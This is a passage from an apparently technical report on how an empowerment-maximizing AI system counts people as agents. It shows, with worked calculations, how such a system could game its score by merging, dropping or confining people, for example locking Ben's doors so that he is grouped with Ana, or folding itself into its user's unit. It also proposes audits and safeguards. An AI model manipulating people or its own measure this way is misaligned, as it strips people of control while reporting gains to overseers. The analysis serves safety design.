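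However, forgetful individuals produce circles too. Someone who writes a note today and forgets its meaning by tomorrow faces the same problem as the human and the robot. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, apply the same mathematics to forgetful agents and to teams. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) goes further and treats a team with one goal as a single player who forgets, as when Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin.

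People who share all their information are harder still to separate. In the team games of *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), an imaginary coordinator makes every member's decisions, and differences in what the members know appear as gaps in the coordinator's memory. Two colleagues who want the same thing and tell each other everything would leave no gaps, so they would look like one agent with a perfect memory. The proposed repair would separate people by what they know, which doesn't reliably show how many people there are.

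### The choice of variables

The results also depend on what the modeller puts in the model. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of the thermometer's readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
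| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of the three models is wrong. Somebody chose the blueprint to get correct readings, and it is also reasonable to say that somebody decided to build a certain kind of thermometer. The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision variable in the second and a utility variable in the third, even though the object and its history are the same.

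MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) add a second criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It carries some weight because two of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The method requires the modeller to say which variables are mechanisms, but doesn't define "mechanism". The same mouse in the same maze can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

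Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no method could avoid this kind of dependence. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice. For example, a person's boundary may or may not include the stick in their hand, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof, and they don't settle how to choose a frame. An experimenter who has fixed the variables and their mechanisms can still get a definite answer, and can still be wrong about it. But the designer is still stipulating at an earlier step, because the choice of variables largely determines which agents the experiment finds.

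### A firm with one profit variable

This example of a firm is an inference from the algorithm, not a published result. In it, the manager, clerk and technician from the earlier example each get a share of the profit and adjust their work to increase it. The modeller includes the three people's decisions and only one utility candidate, the firm's profit, because the firm records that figure. When the experimenter changes how profit depends on their work, all three respond. Every response is terminal, so step 5 connects them, and the algorithm reports one agent.

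Now suppose the modeller adds each person's pay to the model. If the link between profit and pay is cut, everyone stops responding to profit, so the algorithm classifies profit as a chance variable. Each person responds to their own pay, so the algorithm returns three agents, even though nobody in the firm has changed.

The results would also apply when the scheduling system chooses between plan X, which gives the clerk no choice, and plan Y, which gives everyone four options.

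| Utilities that people respond to | Agents found | Plan with the higher $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's profit | One | X |
| Their own pay | Three | Y |
| Their own pay, and the manager also cares about the clerk's | Two: manager with clerk, technician | X |
| Their own pay, and the technician also cares about the manager's | Two: manager with technician, clerk | Y |

In the third row, the manager's decisions respond to the clerk's pay for its own sake, so the algorithm merges the two of them. The result is perverse, because the manager's concern for the clerk leads the system to choose the plan that leaves the clerk with nothing to decide. Families, friends and committed colleagues would also be at risk of merging. This is consistent with the algorithm's first assumption, which excludes people who share a utility, but such people are common in the populations that an empowerment-maximizing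 system would serve.

### Why the experiments are hard to run on people

Kenton and colleagues recommend their method especially where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. Their own examples, though, are thought experiments. These can expose a badly drawn model, but the modeller must already know how everyone would respond.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The simplest version of the first algorithm tests each variable under every combination of settings of all the others. Three decisions, one profit figure and their four mechanisms make eight variables, which would require up to 1,024 experiments even if each had only two settings. Ten people with one decision and one pay variable each would require up to 22 trillion experiments. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient procedures exist, but each experiment must still run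 long enough for people to learn about the change and settle into new habits.

Some of the experiments would be objectionable even if they were quick. To find out whether the clerk responds to a change in pay, the experimenter has to hold everyone else's decision rules fixed, which means dictating how the manager and the technician behave. Step 3 is worse, because it checks that people stop responding when their actions have no effect, and the experimenter has to create that condition. While it lasts, they have 0 bits of empowerment over everything in the model, so a system that exists to protect people's control would have to take it away to find out whose control to protect.

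Keeping the change secret wouldn't help, because the test works only if people know about it. Partial knowledge can also distort the result. If a firm tells its managers but not its clerks about a new bonus, the clerks don't respond and so don't look like agents. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. A modeller can then represent the problem, provided they know which agents have heard about which interventions.

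Institutions add another difficulty, because nobody can rerun a hospital or a central bank under dozens of different laws with everything else unchanged. A tax reform or a new pay scheme sometimes provides one such change, but many other things usually change at the same time. A designer would probably do better to ask people what they want and what they can do, and to save experiments for the software in the system.

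### Later causal work

Researchers have since measured degrees of goal-directedness, challenged the idea that anyone can measure it objectively, and worked out when a group behaves as one agent. None of this work gives a rule for counting the people behind a shared utility.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with $k$ options, the score in bits is

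$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(D)-\log_2\tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta(D)$ is the probability that a goal-seeker with precision $\beta$ would make the choice the system made. A mouse that heads for the cheese every time scores 1 bit, one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure needs no separate mechanism variables. It does require the ability to try out different policies in the environment, and it depends heavily on which variables the modeller chooses.

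The modeller also has to choose which decisions to score together. Suppose two mice in separate mazes each always go to their own cheese. Each mouse scores 1 bit on its own, and the pair scores 2 bits as a single agent that wants as much total cheese as possible. The totals are equal, so the score doesn't favour counting the mice as two agents or as one, even though they never interact.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, put two mice in a grid where each can see what the other does. If the mice compete, neither can choose well without reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They recommend watching goal-directed behaviour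 emerge in realistic simulations of many agents. That may be good advice for safety testing, but it doesn't help find agents' boundaries, since whoever builds the simulation normally has to specify the agents first.

Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to dealing with shared utilities. They consider two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Both agents receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Two departments choosing between old software (0) and new software (1) could face these payoffs. If each department responds only to what the other is doing, both may stay with the old software, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new software, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the pair. If each department instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick the new software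 and the one-agent model is valid.

This is an improvement on step 5, which would merge the departments in both cases. But the test requires the modeller to know the individual agents and how they reason before asking whether they form a group. It also answers a different question from the one an empowerment-maximizing system faces, since a couple who coordinate perfectly pass as one agent even though they are still two people. One of the paper's theorems shows that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be an agent in any interesting sense if none of its members' mechanisms respond to anything, as with a heap of rocks.

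Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well countries can stand in for their citizens. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline forecast of no change.

| Voting rule | Reduction in error compared with the baseline |
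|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences truthfully because of payments, and the country maximizes the total benefit | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The first result is unsurprising, because under that rule a country's total benefit has the same mathematical form as one citizen's. The median rule is a more informative test, and the one-agent model predicted well there too. Both results therefore support treating the country as the unit. But the largest simulated country had 412 citizens, and one person's vote can barely move the median of 412. A system that treated the country as one agent because that model predicts well would count control that almost no citizen has.

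## When the system gains by changing the boundaries

Counting a country as one agent credits it with control that its citizens lack and produces a higher population score than counting the citizens separately. Anyone who considers the score when choosing the units therefore has a reason to choose large ones. The score can influence this choice in three ways.

A designer may pick a convenient partition before the system runs, like the manager who lists a whole department as one agent. The motive can be innocent, for example if the firm organizes its records by department.

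The system may pick the partition itself while it learns its world model. Suppose it has two models of a firm that predict orders equally well, one with a buyer and an analyst and the other with a single purchasing department. If it keeps the model that leads to the higher score, it will keep the one with the department, even though both models describe the same firm.

The system may also change people's circumstances until its detection method groups them into different agents. Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach four rooms, so that $P$ is 1. Every night, the system identifies agents again by clustering recorded movements. It could lock Ben's doors and open them only when Ana walks through, so that he can go only where she goes. Clustering tends to merge people who move alike, so it might now find one agent with four rooms. $P$ would then rise to 2, even though Ben has lost every choice.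 If the system still counted Ana and Ben separately, $P$ would fall to −0.32.

A system that learns by trial and error would come to take such actions more often if they happened to raise its score, even without any intention to cheat. The empowerment experiments described earlier could not have shown this, because the researchers fixed the agents in advance.

### Voting districts and map zones

Politicians have long exploited a similar freedom by gerrymandering, which means drawing electoral districts to favour a party. One technique, called packing, concentrates the other party's voters in a few districts, which that party wins by larger margins than it needs. Another, called cracking, spreads those voters across many districts so that there are too few to win any of them. Suppose there are five districts of five voters each, and 15 of the 25 voters support the Blue party while 10 support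 the Green party.

| Map | Blue votes in each district | Blue seats | Green seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green voters cracked | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue voters packed | 5, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 3 |

Geographers call a more general version of this the modifiable areal unit problem. Statistics about areas depend on how the map is divided. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, distinguishes the effect of scale (the number and size of the areas) from the effect of zoning (where their borders run). The partitions of A, B and C under plans X and Y showed both effects. Going from three units to one changes the scale, while grouping A with B instead of with C changes only the zoning.

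In one documented example, the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C., was 69.2% for the city as a whole, but averaged 72.4% across census tracts and 56.1% across zip codes (Wong 2004, *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*). The figures probably differ because the averages count each area equally, however many people live there.

Moving borders can change the results even when the number of areas stays the same. Openshaw and Alvanides, in *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, mapped unemployment around Leeds and Bradford by combining 2,315 small census districts into 63 official wards, and then into 63 new zones with roughly equal numbers of economically active people. The second map showed lower unemployment in some places and one or two new black spots. Openshaw and Alvanides saw this flexibility as a useful tool and had a computer design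 zones to optimize whatever function the user chose. They also warned that users who can choose their own zones will get an even wider range of results. An empowerment-maximizing system that chose its own units would be like those users, and the function it optimized would be the score.

The choice of areas can also reverse a conclusion. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, measured the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote in the 2020 presidential election across congressional districts. It was almost perfectly negative in Idaho and almost perfectly positive in Minnesota and Louisiana. Idaho is a weak example because it has only two districts, and two points always lie on a straight line. Their simulations are better evidence. In one setting, they moved the borders without changing the size of the areas, and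 in 28 of 80 pairs of maps, an effect was statistically significant on one map but not the other.

As with counted control, grouping the same people into different electoral districts can change the result. But electoral districts have limits that units of control lack. An American state has a fixed number of seats, its congressional districts must have nearly equal populations, and each voter has one vote in one district. One party can gain a seat only if another loses it, so somebody has a reason to object, and anyone can compare a party's share of the seats with its share of the votes.

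The total amount of control the system counts is not fixed. When the system treats several people as one agent, its score can rise without anyone else's score falling, and a person who loses by the merger may not appear in the results at all. There is no equivalent of an election's total vote to compare the results with unless someone also calculates the score for each person separately.

Gerrymandering also takes skill, since a badly drawn map can backfire. Lee and colleagues found that moving borders changed their results unpredictably. Under $P$, the direction of the change is predictable because larger units nearly always score better, and the best partition usually puts everybody in a single unit.

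### What each aggregation rule rewards

The calculations from here on are original to this report and use $\xi=1$. Dropping a unit always raises $P$, as it did when Ben died, because it removes a positive term from the sum inside the logarithm.

Heitzig and Potham want $P$ to focus on people who lack power, so they require, as an axiom, that adding an all-powerful person leave $P$ unchanged. Deleting Ben from the list therefore raises the score by exactly as much as giving him unlimited power would.

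Merging raises $P$ as well. Two separate units with $x$ and $y$ bits add $2^{-x}+2^{-y}$ to the sum. If their choices do not interfere, the merged unit has $x+y$ bits. When neither $x$ nor $y$ is negative,

$$2^{-(x+y)}=2^{-x}\cdot 2^{-y}\le\min\left(2^{-x},\,2^{-y}\right)<2^{-x}+2^{-y}$$

so the sum falls. The same argument works for any positive $\xi$.

The system gains most by merging the people with the fewest options. Someone with only one option adds 1 to the sum, and merging them with anyone else removes that 1, just as deleting them would. Helping them lowers the sum by less, because a second option would remove only half of the 1 and no finite number of options would remove all of it.

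Merging people into one unit usually raises $P$, even when their choices interfere. $P$ rises whenever the merged unit has at least as much power as its weaker member, and sometimes when it has less. Two people who each have eight options together add ¼ to the sum. Counting them as one unit raises $P$ as long as that unit has more than four options, so the system could merge them, leave them with five options in total, and still raise $P$.

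There is an exception when both people have negative power, which the 2025 version of the measure allows. If two people each face a pure lottery among four outcomes, each has −2 bits of power. $P$ is then −3 if the system counts them separately and −4 if it merges them. The 2026 version excludes such cases by requiring that every state satisfy at least one of each person's possible goals, which keeps everyone's power at 0 or above.

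Other rules reward different changes. The table starts with three people who have 2 bits each and whose choices do not interfere.

| Change | Plain sum | Mean | Minimum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.415 |
| Merge two people | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.678 |
| Merge all three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Split one person into two 1-bit units | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.585 |
| Drop one person | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
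| Add a person with 1 bit | 7 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.322 |

Merging all three produces the same empty gain as under plan Y, from 0.415 to 6. To reach 6 with the three counted separately, the system would have to give each of them 192 options instead of 4.

Merging units raises the mean because the same total is divided among fewer units. The system can also raise the mean by dropping a unit below it or adding one above it. The minimum depends only on the weakest unit, so the system can raise it by dropping that unit or merging it with a stronger one, provided no other unit is equally weak.

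A system cannot raise a plain sum by merging or splitting people whose choices do not interfere. It can raise the sum by adding units, such as by listing Ana twice. Merging also changes the sum when choices interact, as it did for the trio that voted by parity. A designer could still adopt the plain sum as a defence against merging, but would give up the protection that $P$ offers to people with few options. For example, the plain sum favoured leaving Ana with one room so that Ben could have eight.

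Using $P$ as a limit instead of a target would not solve the problem. Heitzig and Potham's design with two lists lets the system help its user as long as the population's long-run power does not fall below its present level. If the system first merged the three people in the table, two of them could lose every choice and the third could drop to two options, and $P$ would still be 1, above the original 0.415.

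Making the system favour high-scoring actions, instead of always taking the best one, doesn't help much either. In the 2026 design, the odds of one action over another are $2^{\beta_r\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their long-term scores and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the system maximizes. If the gain from merging the trio carried over fully into the long-term score, the system would be 48 times as likely to merge them as to leave them separate, even at $\beta_r=1$.

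### A person and a robot in one unit

Merging does the most harm when one of the merged agents is the AI system itself. Suppose a person has two options (1 bit) and a robot has 1,024 (10 bits). A detection method could treat them as one agent, as causal discovery does when a human and a robot share a goal. If their choices do not interfere, the merged agent's measured empowerment is 11 bits.

| What the robot does | Person | Robot | Score, person counted alone | Score, both in one unit |
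|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 10 bits | 1 | 11 |
| Doubles the person's options | 2 bits | 10 bits | 2 | 12 |
| Doubles its own options | 1 bit | 11 bits | 1 | 12 |
| Removes the person's choice and quadruples its own options | 0 bits | 12 bits | 0 | 12 |

The last three actions earn the same score when the robot counts as part of the person's unit. A robot could probably enlarge its own options, by acquiring tools or computing power, more easily than it could enlarge a person's. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot's power to grow somewhat as a side effect of helping people. In a merged unit, that growth would count directly toward the goal.

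When other people are on the list too, $P$ limits the reward for the robot's growth. A unit with 11 bits adds only 1/2048 to the sum, so further growth barely changes the score. But this also removes the protection of a person merged with the robot. Suppose Ana is that person and Ben is a separate unit. Taking away Ana's last choice raises the sum by only 1/2048, and giving Ben one more option outweighs that even if he already has 44. If the system counted Ana as a separate unit and Ben had at least two options, no number of extra options for him could make up for her loss.

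The figure of 11 bits assumes that the robot can bring about outcomes of its own. If Ana and the robot can only choose among the same eight outcomes, the unit has at most 3 bits. That limit would protect people better from a narrow device, such as a door controller, than from a general-purpose assistant, whose effects reach far beyond anything its user does.

An assistant might also cause the merger. If it drafted all of Ana's messages and scheduled her day, it would be hard to distinguish her from the assistant using a method that looks for statistical separation. The method would be most likely to count the assistant as part of her if she relied on it for everything.

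### Convenient world models

Heitzig and Potham's framework fixes the set of humans, so the robot cannot regroup them while the system operates. It can change what Ana and Ben are able to do, but not whether the score counts them as two people. Heitzig and Potham build this restriction into their notation without arguing for it as a safeguard, and it does not protect choices made before the system operates, such as who belongs to the set and how the world model represents them.

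They do warn about those earlier choices. They call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail, and suggest examining how designers train the world model, how much detail they give it (its granularity) and which goals they treat as possible. Mistakes in any of these could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and therefore "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. The 2025 paper had mentioned only the training of the world model, and the later paper added granularity and goals.

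A model's level of detail can determine how it divides the world into agents without anybody noticing. A hospital model with one variable for each ward cannot represent what a single nurse can do. Coarser models also take less computation, so a designer has an honest reason to choose the kind of model that raises the score.

Heitzig and Potham warn about inaccurate models, and accuracy can be tested. If a model exaggerates what Ana can do, it will eventually predict something she fails to do. A convenient partition is harder to catch because it can be accurate. The model that treats the purchasing department as a single agent may predict every order correctly, so further training on orders would not push the system to separate the buyer from the analyst.

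This suggests that the training process should never let the system use $P$ to choose between world models. If two models predict equally well, the system could keep the one that represents people individually. That model takes more compute to run, and somebody still has to tell the system which of its variables are people.

### Fixing the list of people

The simplest remedy is a fixed list of individuals that the system cannot edit. The system then cannot merge, split or drop units while it runs. If the list names every person separately, the designer also cannot group people in convenient ways. A fixed list causes problems when the population changes.

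Suppose a hospital updates the list of people its robot counts once a month. A patient who arrives the day after an update is not counted for up to four weeks. With ten people who have two options each, $P$ is −2.32, and adding an eleventh person with two options would lower it to −2.46. A system that could foresee the update would therefore have a small reason to delay that person's admission.

Keeping dead people on the list with 0 bits stops the system from gaining when somebody dies, but each of them permanently adds 1 to the sum, and their number grows over the years. These additions don't change the ranking of states by $P$, but they shrink the differences in $P$ between states. If Ana is the only person on the list, giving her a second option raises $P$ by 1. If the list also contains 100 dead people, the same help raises it by about 0.007.

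This matters for a system that favours better actions only in proportion to how much better they are. If $\beta_r$ is 5 and only the immediate score counts, the system is 32 times as likely to help Ana as not when she is alone on the list, but only about 1.03 times as likely when the 100 dead people are also on it. The designer would have to increase $\beta_r$ as dead people accumulated on the list, which would also make the system exploit errors in its measure more strongly.

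### Holding the partition still while comparing plans

A more flexible remedy is to let the partition change, but never in the middle of a comparison. The system would take three steps:

1. Record the current partition.
2. Score every plan under that partition, including plans that would later cause the detection method to regroup people.
3. Carry out the chosen plan, and only then update the partition.

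This blocks the plan to lock Ben's doors. Under the partition from before the plan, Ana and Ben are separate, so the plan lowers $P$ from 1 to −0.32, regardless of what the clustering method would find the next morning. This also deals with deaths. The system counts Ben at 0 bits when it scores a plan that would kill him, but once he has died of any cause, the next comparison can leave him out.

People who are not yet present are still missing from the comparison. The designer could add everyone whom the world model expects to arrive if the system does nothing, such as patients with appointments and babies due next month. The system then couldn't improve its score by turning them away. Heitzig and Potham mention a related technique, querying the world model about hypothetical situations, as a possible way to handle the problem that the model's predictions influence what happens. With this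 addition, the system would have to predict a world in which it does not act. It would also give no weight to people who arrive only because of its plan, including a child whose parents would not otherwise have met.

Suppose the designer changes this remedy to reward each improvement as it happens, measured under the partition in use that day. Ana and Ben can each reach four rooms in the building they share with Cara, who can reach two.

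| Day | Partition | Action | Change in $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana and Ben together, Cara separate | Lock Ben's doors | −0.415 |
| Tuesday | All three separate | Unlock Ben's doors | +0.807 |

If the system can influence how the detection method groups people, it can repeat this cycle and gain about 0.39 each time, while Ben spends half his days locked in. To prevent this, the designer has to score the whole cycle under one partition, so that the lock and the release cancel out.

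Keeping the partition fixed also keeps any errors in it, so this remedy protects people only if somebody drew the partition well at the start. If the system already counts the manager and the clerk as one unit, it will score every plan that way.

### Separating the boundary-drawer from the optimizer

Some American states leave redistricting to independent commissions, so that the politicians who gain from a map do not draw it. Similarly, a separate team, or a separate model trained only to identify people, could divide the world into agents without access to the scores. This is the most direct way to deal with a designer who has a stake in the result, and it also prevents the system, while it learns, from selecting a partition that raises its score.

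A commission needs reasons for its choice. For geographical data, Lee and colleagues recommend using the theory behind a study to justify its choice of unit, and they warn that smaller units are not automatically more valid. In a firm, the team should likewise say whose control the system is supposed to protect before anyone calculates how each answer would change the score. If the purpose is to protect individual workers, the department is the wrong unit however well it predicts.

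Even when a separate team or model draws the boundaries, the system can still change people's circumstances and so shape what that team or model observes. If Ben can move only when Ana does, an independent clustering method will merge them as readily as the system's own method would.

The system can also exploit mistakes it did not cause. Suppose the independent model identifies people correctly under 99 possible work schedules but treats three people with 2 bits each as one unit under the hundredth. That schedule will score about 5.6 bits too high. A system that searches all 100 schedules for the highest score is therefore likely to choose that one, even though it has no access to the boundaries and no information about the error.

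Combining separation with a held partition closes this gap, because the independent model then draws the boundaries once, from the situation before the plan, instead of redrawing them for every imagined future. However, the system adapts more slowly. When a new employee starts or a committee takes over a decision, somebody outside the system has to learn of it and redraw the units, and until then the system will act on outdated boundaries.

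## Checking a division into agents before relying on it

A fixed list and a held partition both preserve any mistakes in the original division, so somebody has to check that division before the system acts on it. An auditor could do this in four steps, starting with recalculations that need only the system's world model and ending with experiments. These steps are a proposal, not an established standard. The calculations below are original and use $\xi=1$ unless stated otherwise.

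### Step 1: Recompute the ranking under other partitions

The auditor rescores the plans that the system compared, using other partitions of the same people, and reports every partition that changes which plan wins. Only the rankings matter, because merging people can raise $P$ without giving anyone a new option. For the manager, clerk and technician, the auditor would find that plan X wins only when the clerk shares a unit with someone.

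Three people can be partitioned in only five ways, so the auditor can try them all. A computer can probably handle the 115,975 partitions of ten people, but twenty people have about 52 trillion. The auditor therefore has to sample partitions for larger groups, and a purely random sample can miss the one that matters most. In the ten-person firm, one plan gave the manager 2,048 options and left the others with no choice, and the other plan gave everyone two options. The manager's plan ranks higher under only one of the 115,975 partitions, which counts the whole firm as a single unit. A random sample of 1,000 partitions has less than a 1% chance of including that partition, even though it is the one a manager would be most likely to propose.

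The sample should therefore begin with partitions that somebody might use, such as everyone separate, everyone together, the official departments and the software accounts. The auditor can then try every partition that merges just two people. For ten people, there are 45 such partitions, and the ones that reverse which plan wins can identify the person whom a merger hides. Suppose one plan gives nine people eight options each and the clerk only one, while another gives all ten people five each. The second plan wins when everyone is separate, but the first wins in the nine mergers that include the clerk.

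The auditor can fill the rest of the sample at random, drawing separately for each number of units. If the auditor instead drew from all partitions of ten people at once, about 86% of those drawn would have four, five or six units, and very coarse or very fine partitions would rarely appear.

This step reveals no problem when all partitions lead to the same plan, even if that plan is bad. For example, a plain sum of bits favours plan X under all five partitions, although plan X leaves the clerk with no choice. Regrouping also cannot reveal anyone missing from the list.

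### Step 2: Report the least powerful member of every group

For each unit, the auditor reports how many options its least powerful member has and how many members have that few. Under plan X, "the manager's office" has 64 options, but the clerk inside it has only one. The auditor can see this gap even when the system uses a plain sum.

The figure should cover only what the member's own actions can bring about. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable entirely because of what other people do, so a measure of reachable states can miss a person's loss of influence. For example, a clerk whose manager sends them to four rooms visits as many rooms as someone who chooses among the four, but has 0 bits of empowerment.

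Each member's figure also depends on what the others do. Shah and colleagues handle this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its own capacity by changing how it acts while the others stay the same. An auditor could instead calculate two figures, one assuming a member cannot predict the others and one assuming the member knows what they will do. In plan J, where the outcome is the parity of three people's strings, these figures are 0 and 4 bits. Such a large gap suggests that the members need information about each other more than extra options.

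The auditor should also report results for more than one time horizon. Yang and colleagues looked three moves ahead in all their experiments, which may be enough in a small grid, but a clerk might have no choice about this afternoon's work and several choices about next year's.

A low empowerment figure is not always a sign of harm, because the members of a group may have control only when they act together. A high figure can also be misleading. Suppose the clerk can either accept a shift or refuse it and be dismissed. The two actions lead to different outcomes, so the clerk has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as somebody choosing between two acceptable shifts. A long-term score might reflect the options the clerk loses by being dismissed, but the number of bits at the moment of choice does not.

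### Step 3: Find out what happens to a member who disagrees

The auditor next asks whether a member can act against the group's choice, whether doing so changes the result, and what the member loses by doing so. The answers can differ even when the score is the same. The trio scores 4 bits whether it decides by parity (plan J) or by majority vote (plan M), but one person cannot change a majority vote when the other two agree, whereas anyone who departs from the agreed string under parity changes the outcome. Under parity, the group therefore keeps its control only while all three cooperate.

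Existing studies provide little evidence about the downsides of disagreeing. The bystanders in Yang's experiments followed fixed rules and never learned to resist the assistant. Heitzig and Potham did not investigate how people affect each other's power, and they recommend combining game theory with studies of real people.

For now, the auditor has to look at past refusals and ask people directly. If a clerk refused a night shift last year, the auditor can check which shifts that clerk received afterwards. The interviews should be private, since a clerk who fears the manager is unlikely to say so in front of the manager.

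If nobody has ever refused, this step may be inconclusive, because the members may agree with each other, be afraid, or not know they can refuse. Even where refusing is safe, the group may be the wrong unit, because the system could later take away the freedom to refuse without lowering the group's score.

### Step 4: Compare the units that different methods find

Finally, the auditor compares the written list with the units found by statistical separation and by experiments. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proves that neither recordings alone nor a list of what affects what alone is enough to identify individuals. The proof uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule.

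In one construction, each cell holds two binary digits. Under a "still" rule, neither digit ever changes. Under a "sliding" rule, the first digit stays where it is and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. The grid starts with the same pattern of first digits in two places, and every second digit is 0. Sliding a row of zeros changes nothing, so if the grid is left undisturbed, the two rules produce identical recordings forever, and no analysis of those recordings could tell the rules apart. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the second digits in the left-hand copy, because the change reaches the right-hand copy only under the sliding rule.

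In another construction, two rules have identical recordings and the same list of what affects what, but one rule passes on everything in a cell and the other passes on a single bit. In the same way, a clerk's report might reach a manager in full or only as a pass-or-fail mark. The clerk affects the manager in both cases, so the auditor also needs to measure how much information gets through. These results are about simple grids, not workplaces, but any method that relies on the same kind of evidence has the same limitation.

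When methods disagree about people, the disagreement suggests what to look for:

| Written list | Recordings | Experiments | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate people | One cluster | Each responds to their own incentives | A shared signal, such as a bell |
| Separate accounts | One cluster | All respond to one person's income | One person controls them all |
| Separate people | Separate clusters | Both respond to the same goal | Shared pay, or concern for each other |
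| No entry | A cluster | It adapts when its incentives change | Someone is missing from the list, or it is an AI agent |
| One person | No cluster | No response | The person has no freedom to respond |

In the last case, two of the three methods would leave the person out, as they might with Ben behind his locked doors, so a majority vote among the methods would be a bad way to settle disagreements.

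Agreement between the methods isn't conclusive either, because they may all share a world model too coarse to show individual people. The label "agent" can also be uninformative. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent if the modeller may assume that it values all outcomes equally, since every action is then equally good. The auditor should therefore ask what behaviour would have shown that a department was not an agent.

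### The case for counting groups

The second step can raise a false alarm when a group, such as a union, has control that none of its members has alone. A score built only from individuals leaves out that control, as in plan J.

People can also achieve things jointly with AI systems. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, discuss an experiment in which people did better with an AI than they had alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. This case does not require a new unit, because the Heitzig–Potham measure already calculates what a person can attain given how the AI behaves. Control shared among several people is harder to credit to any one of them.

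Heitzig and Potham suggest a way to count it in their footnote on the power of groups. The proposal is to define the collective power $I_G$ of any group $G$ by its ability to attain collective goals, and base the population score on all the groups at once. They don't give a formula for this. The simplest choice is to use the same formula as before, with one term for every possible group, including groups of one:

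$$P_{\text{all}}=-\log_2\sum_{G}2^{-\xi I_G}$$

Three people form seven groups. Under plans X and Y, their choices do not interfere, so each group's bits are the sum of its members' bits.

| Group | Bits, plan X | Term, plan X | Bits, plan Y | Term, plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.016 | 2 | 0.250 |
| B | 0 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.250 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| A and B | 6 | 0.016 | 4 | 0.063 |
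| A and C | 9 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.063 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.063 |
| All three | 9 | 0.002 | 6 | 0.016 |
| Sum | | 1.285 | | 0.953 |
| $P_{\text{all}}$ | | −0.362 | | 0.069 |

Plan Y wins, as it does when only individuals count. B still has its own term of 1, which is 78% of the sum under plan X, so nobody can hide B by choosing a convenient partition. Leaving B off the list would still hide it, and would raise plan X's score from −0.362 to 2.81.

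The proposal can also change decisions about joint choices. The next table uses channel capacity to compare parity and majority vote with plan K, which gives each person one private choice between two options.

| Plan | $P$, individuals only | $P_{\text{all}}$, all seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| J (parity) | −1.585 | −2.600 |
| M (majority vote) | −0.830 | −1.020 |
| K (private choices) | −0.585 | −1.248 |

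The system ranks private choices above majority vote if it counts only individuals, but it ranks majority vote higher if it counts all the groups, because any two voters who agree can decide all four questions. The proposal should detect this kind of shared control.

Parity comes last both times, even though the trio controls the outcome completely. Six of the seven groups have no control and each adds 1 to the sum, so the sum would still be 6 if the trio had unlimited power, compared with 2.375 for private choices. Control that only the complete group has therefore barely lowers the sum, although such control is the clearest reason to count groups at all.

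#### Costs and unsettled weights

Ten people form 1,023 groups, and twenty form more than a million. There is a shortcut when choices do not interfere, because the sum then depends only on the individual scores:

$$\sum_G 2^{-I_G}=\prod_h\left(1+2^{-I_h}\right)-1$$

When people's choices don't interfere with each other, the groups add no information beyond the individual scores. When choices do interfere, the system has to calculate each group's power separately and needs a set of collective goals for each group, including groups of people who have never met.

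The groups also overlap. With three people, each person belongs to four of the seven groups, and with ten people, each belongs to 512 of the 1,023. A plain sum over groups would count A's 6 bits four times, giving plan X 36 bits and plan Y 24, so the system would choose plan X, which leaves B with nothing.

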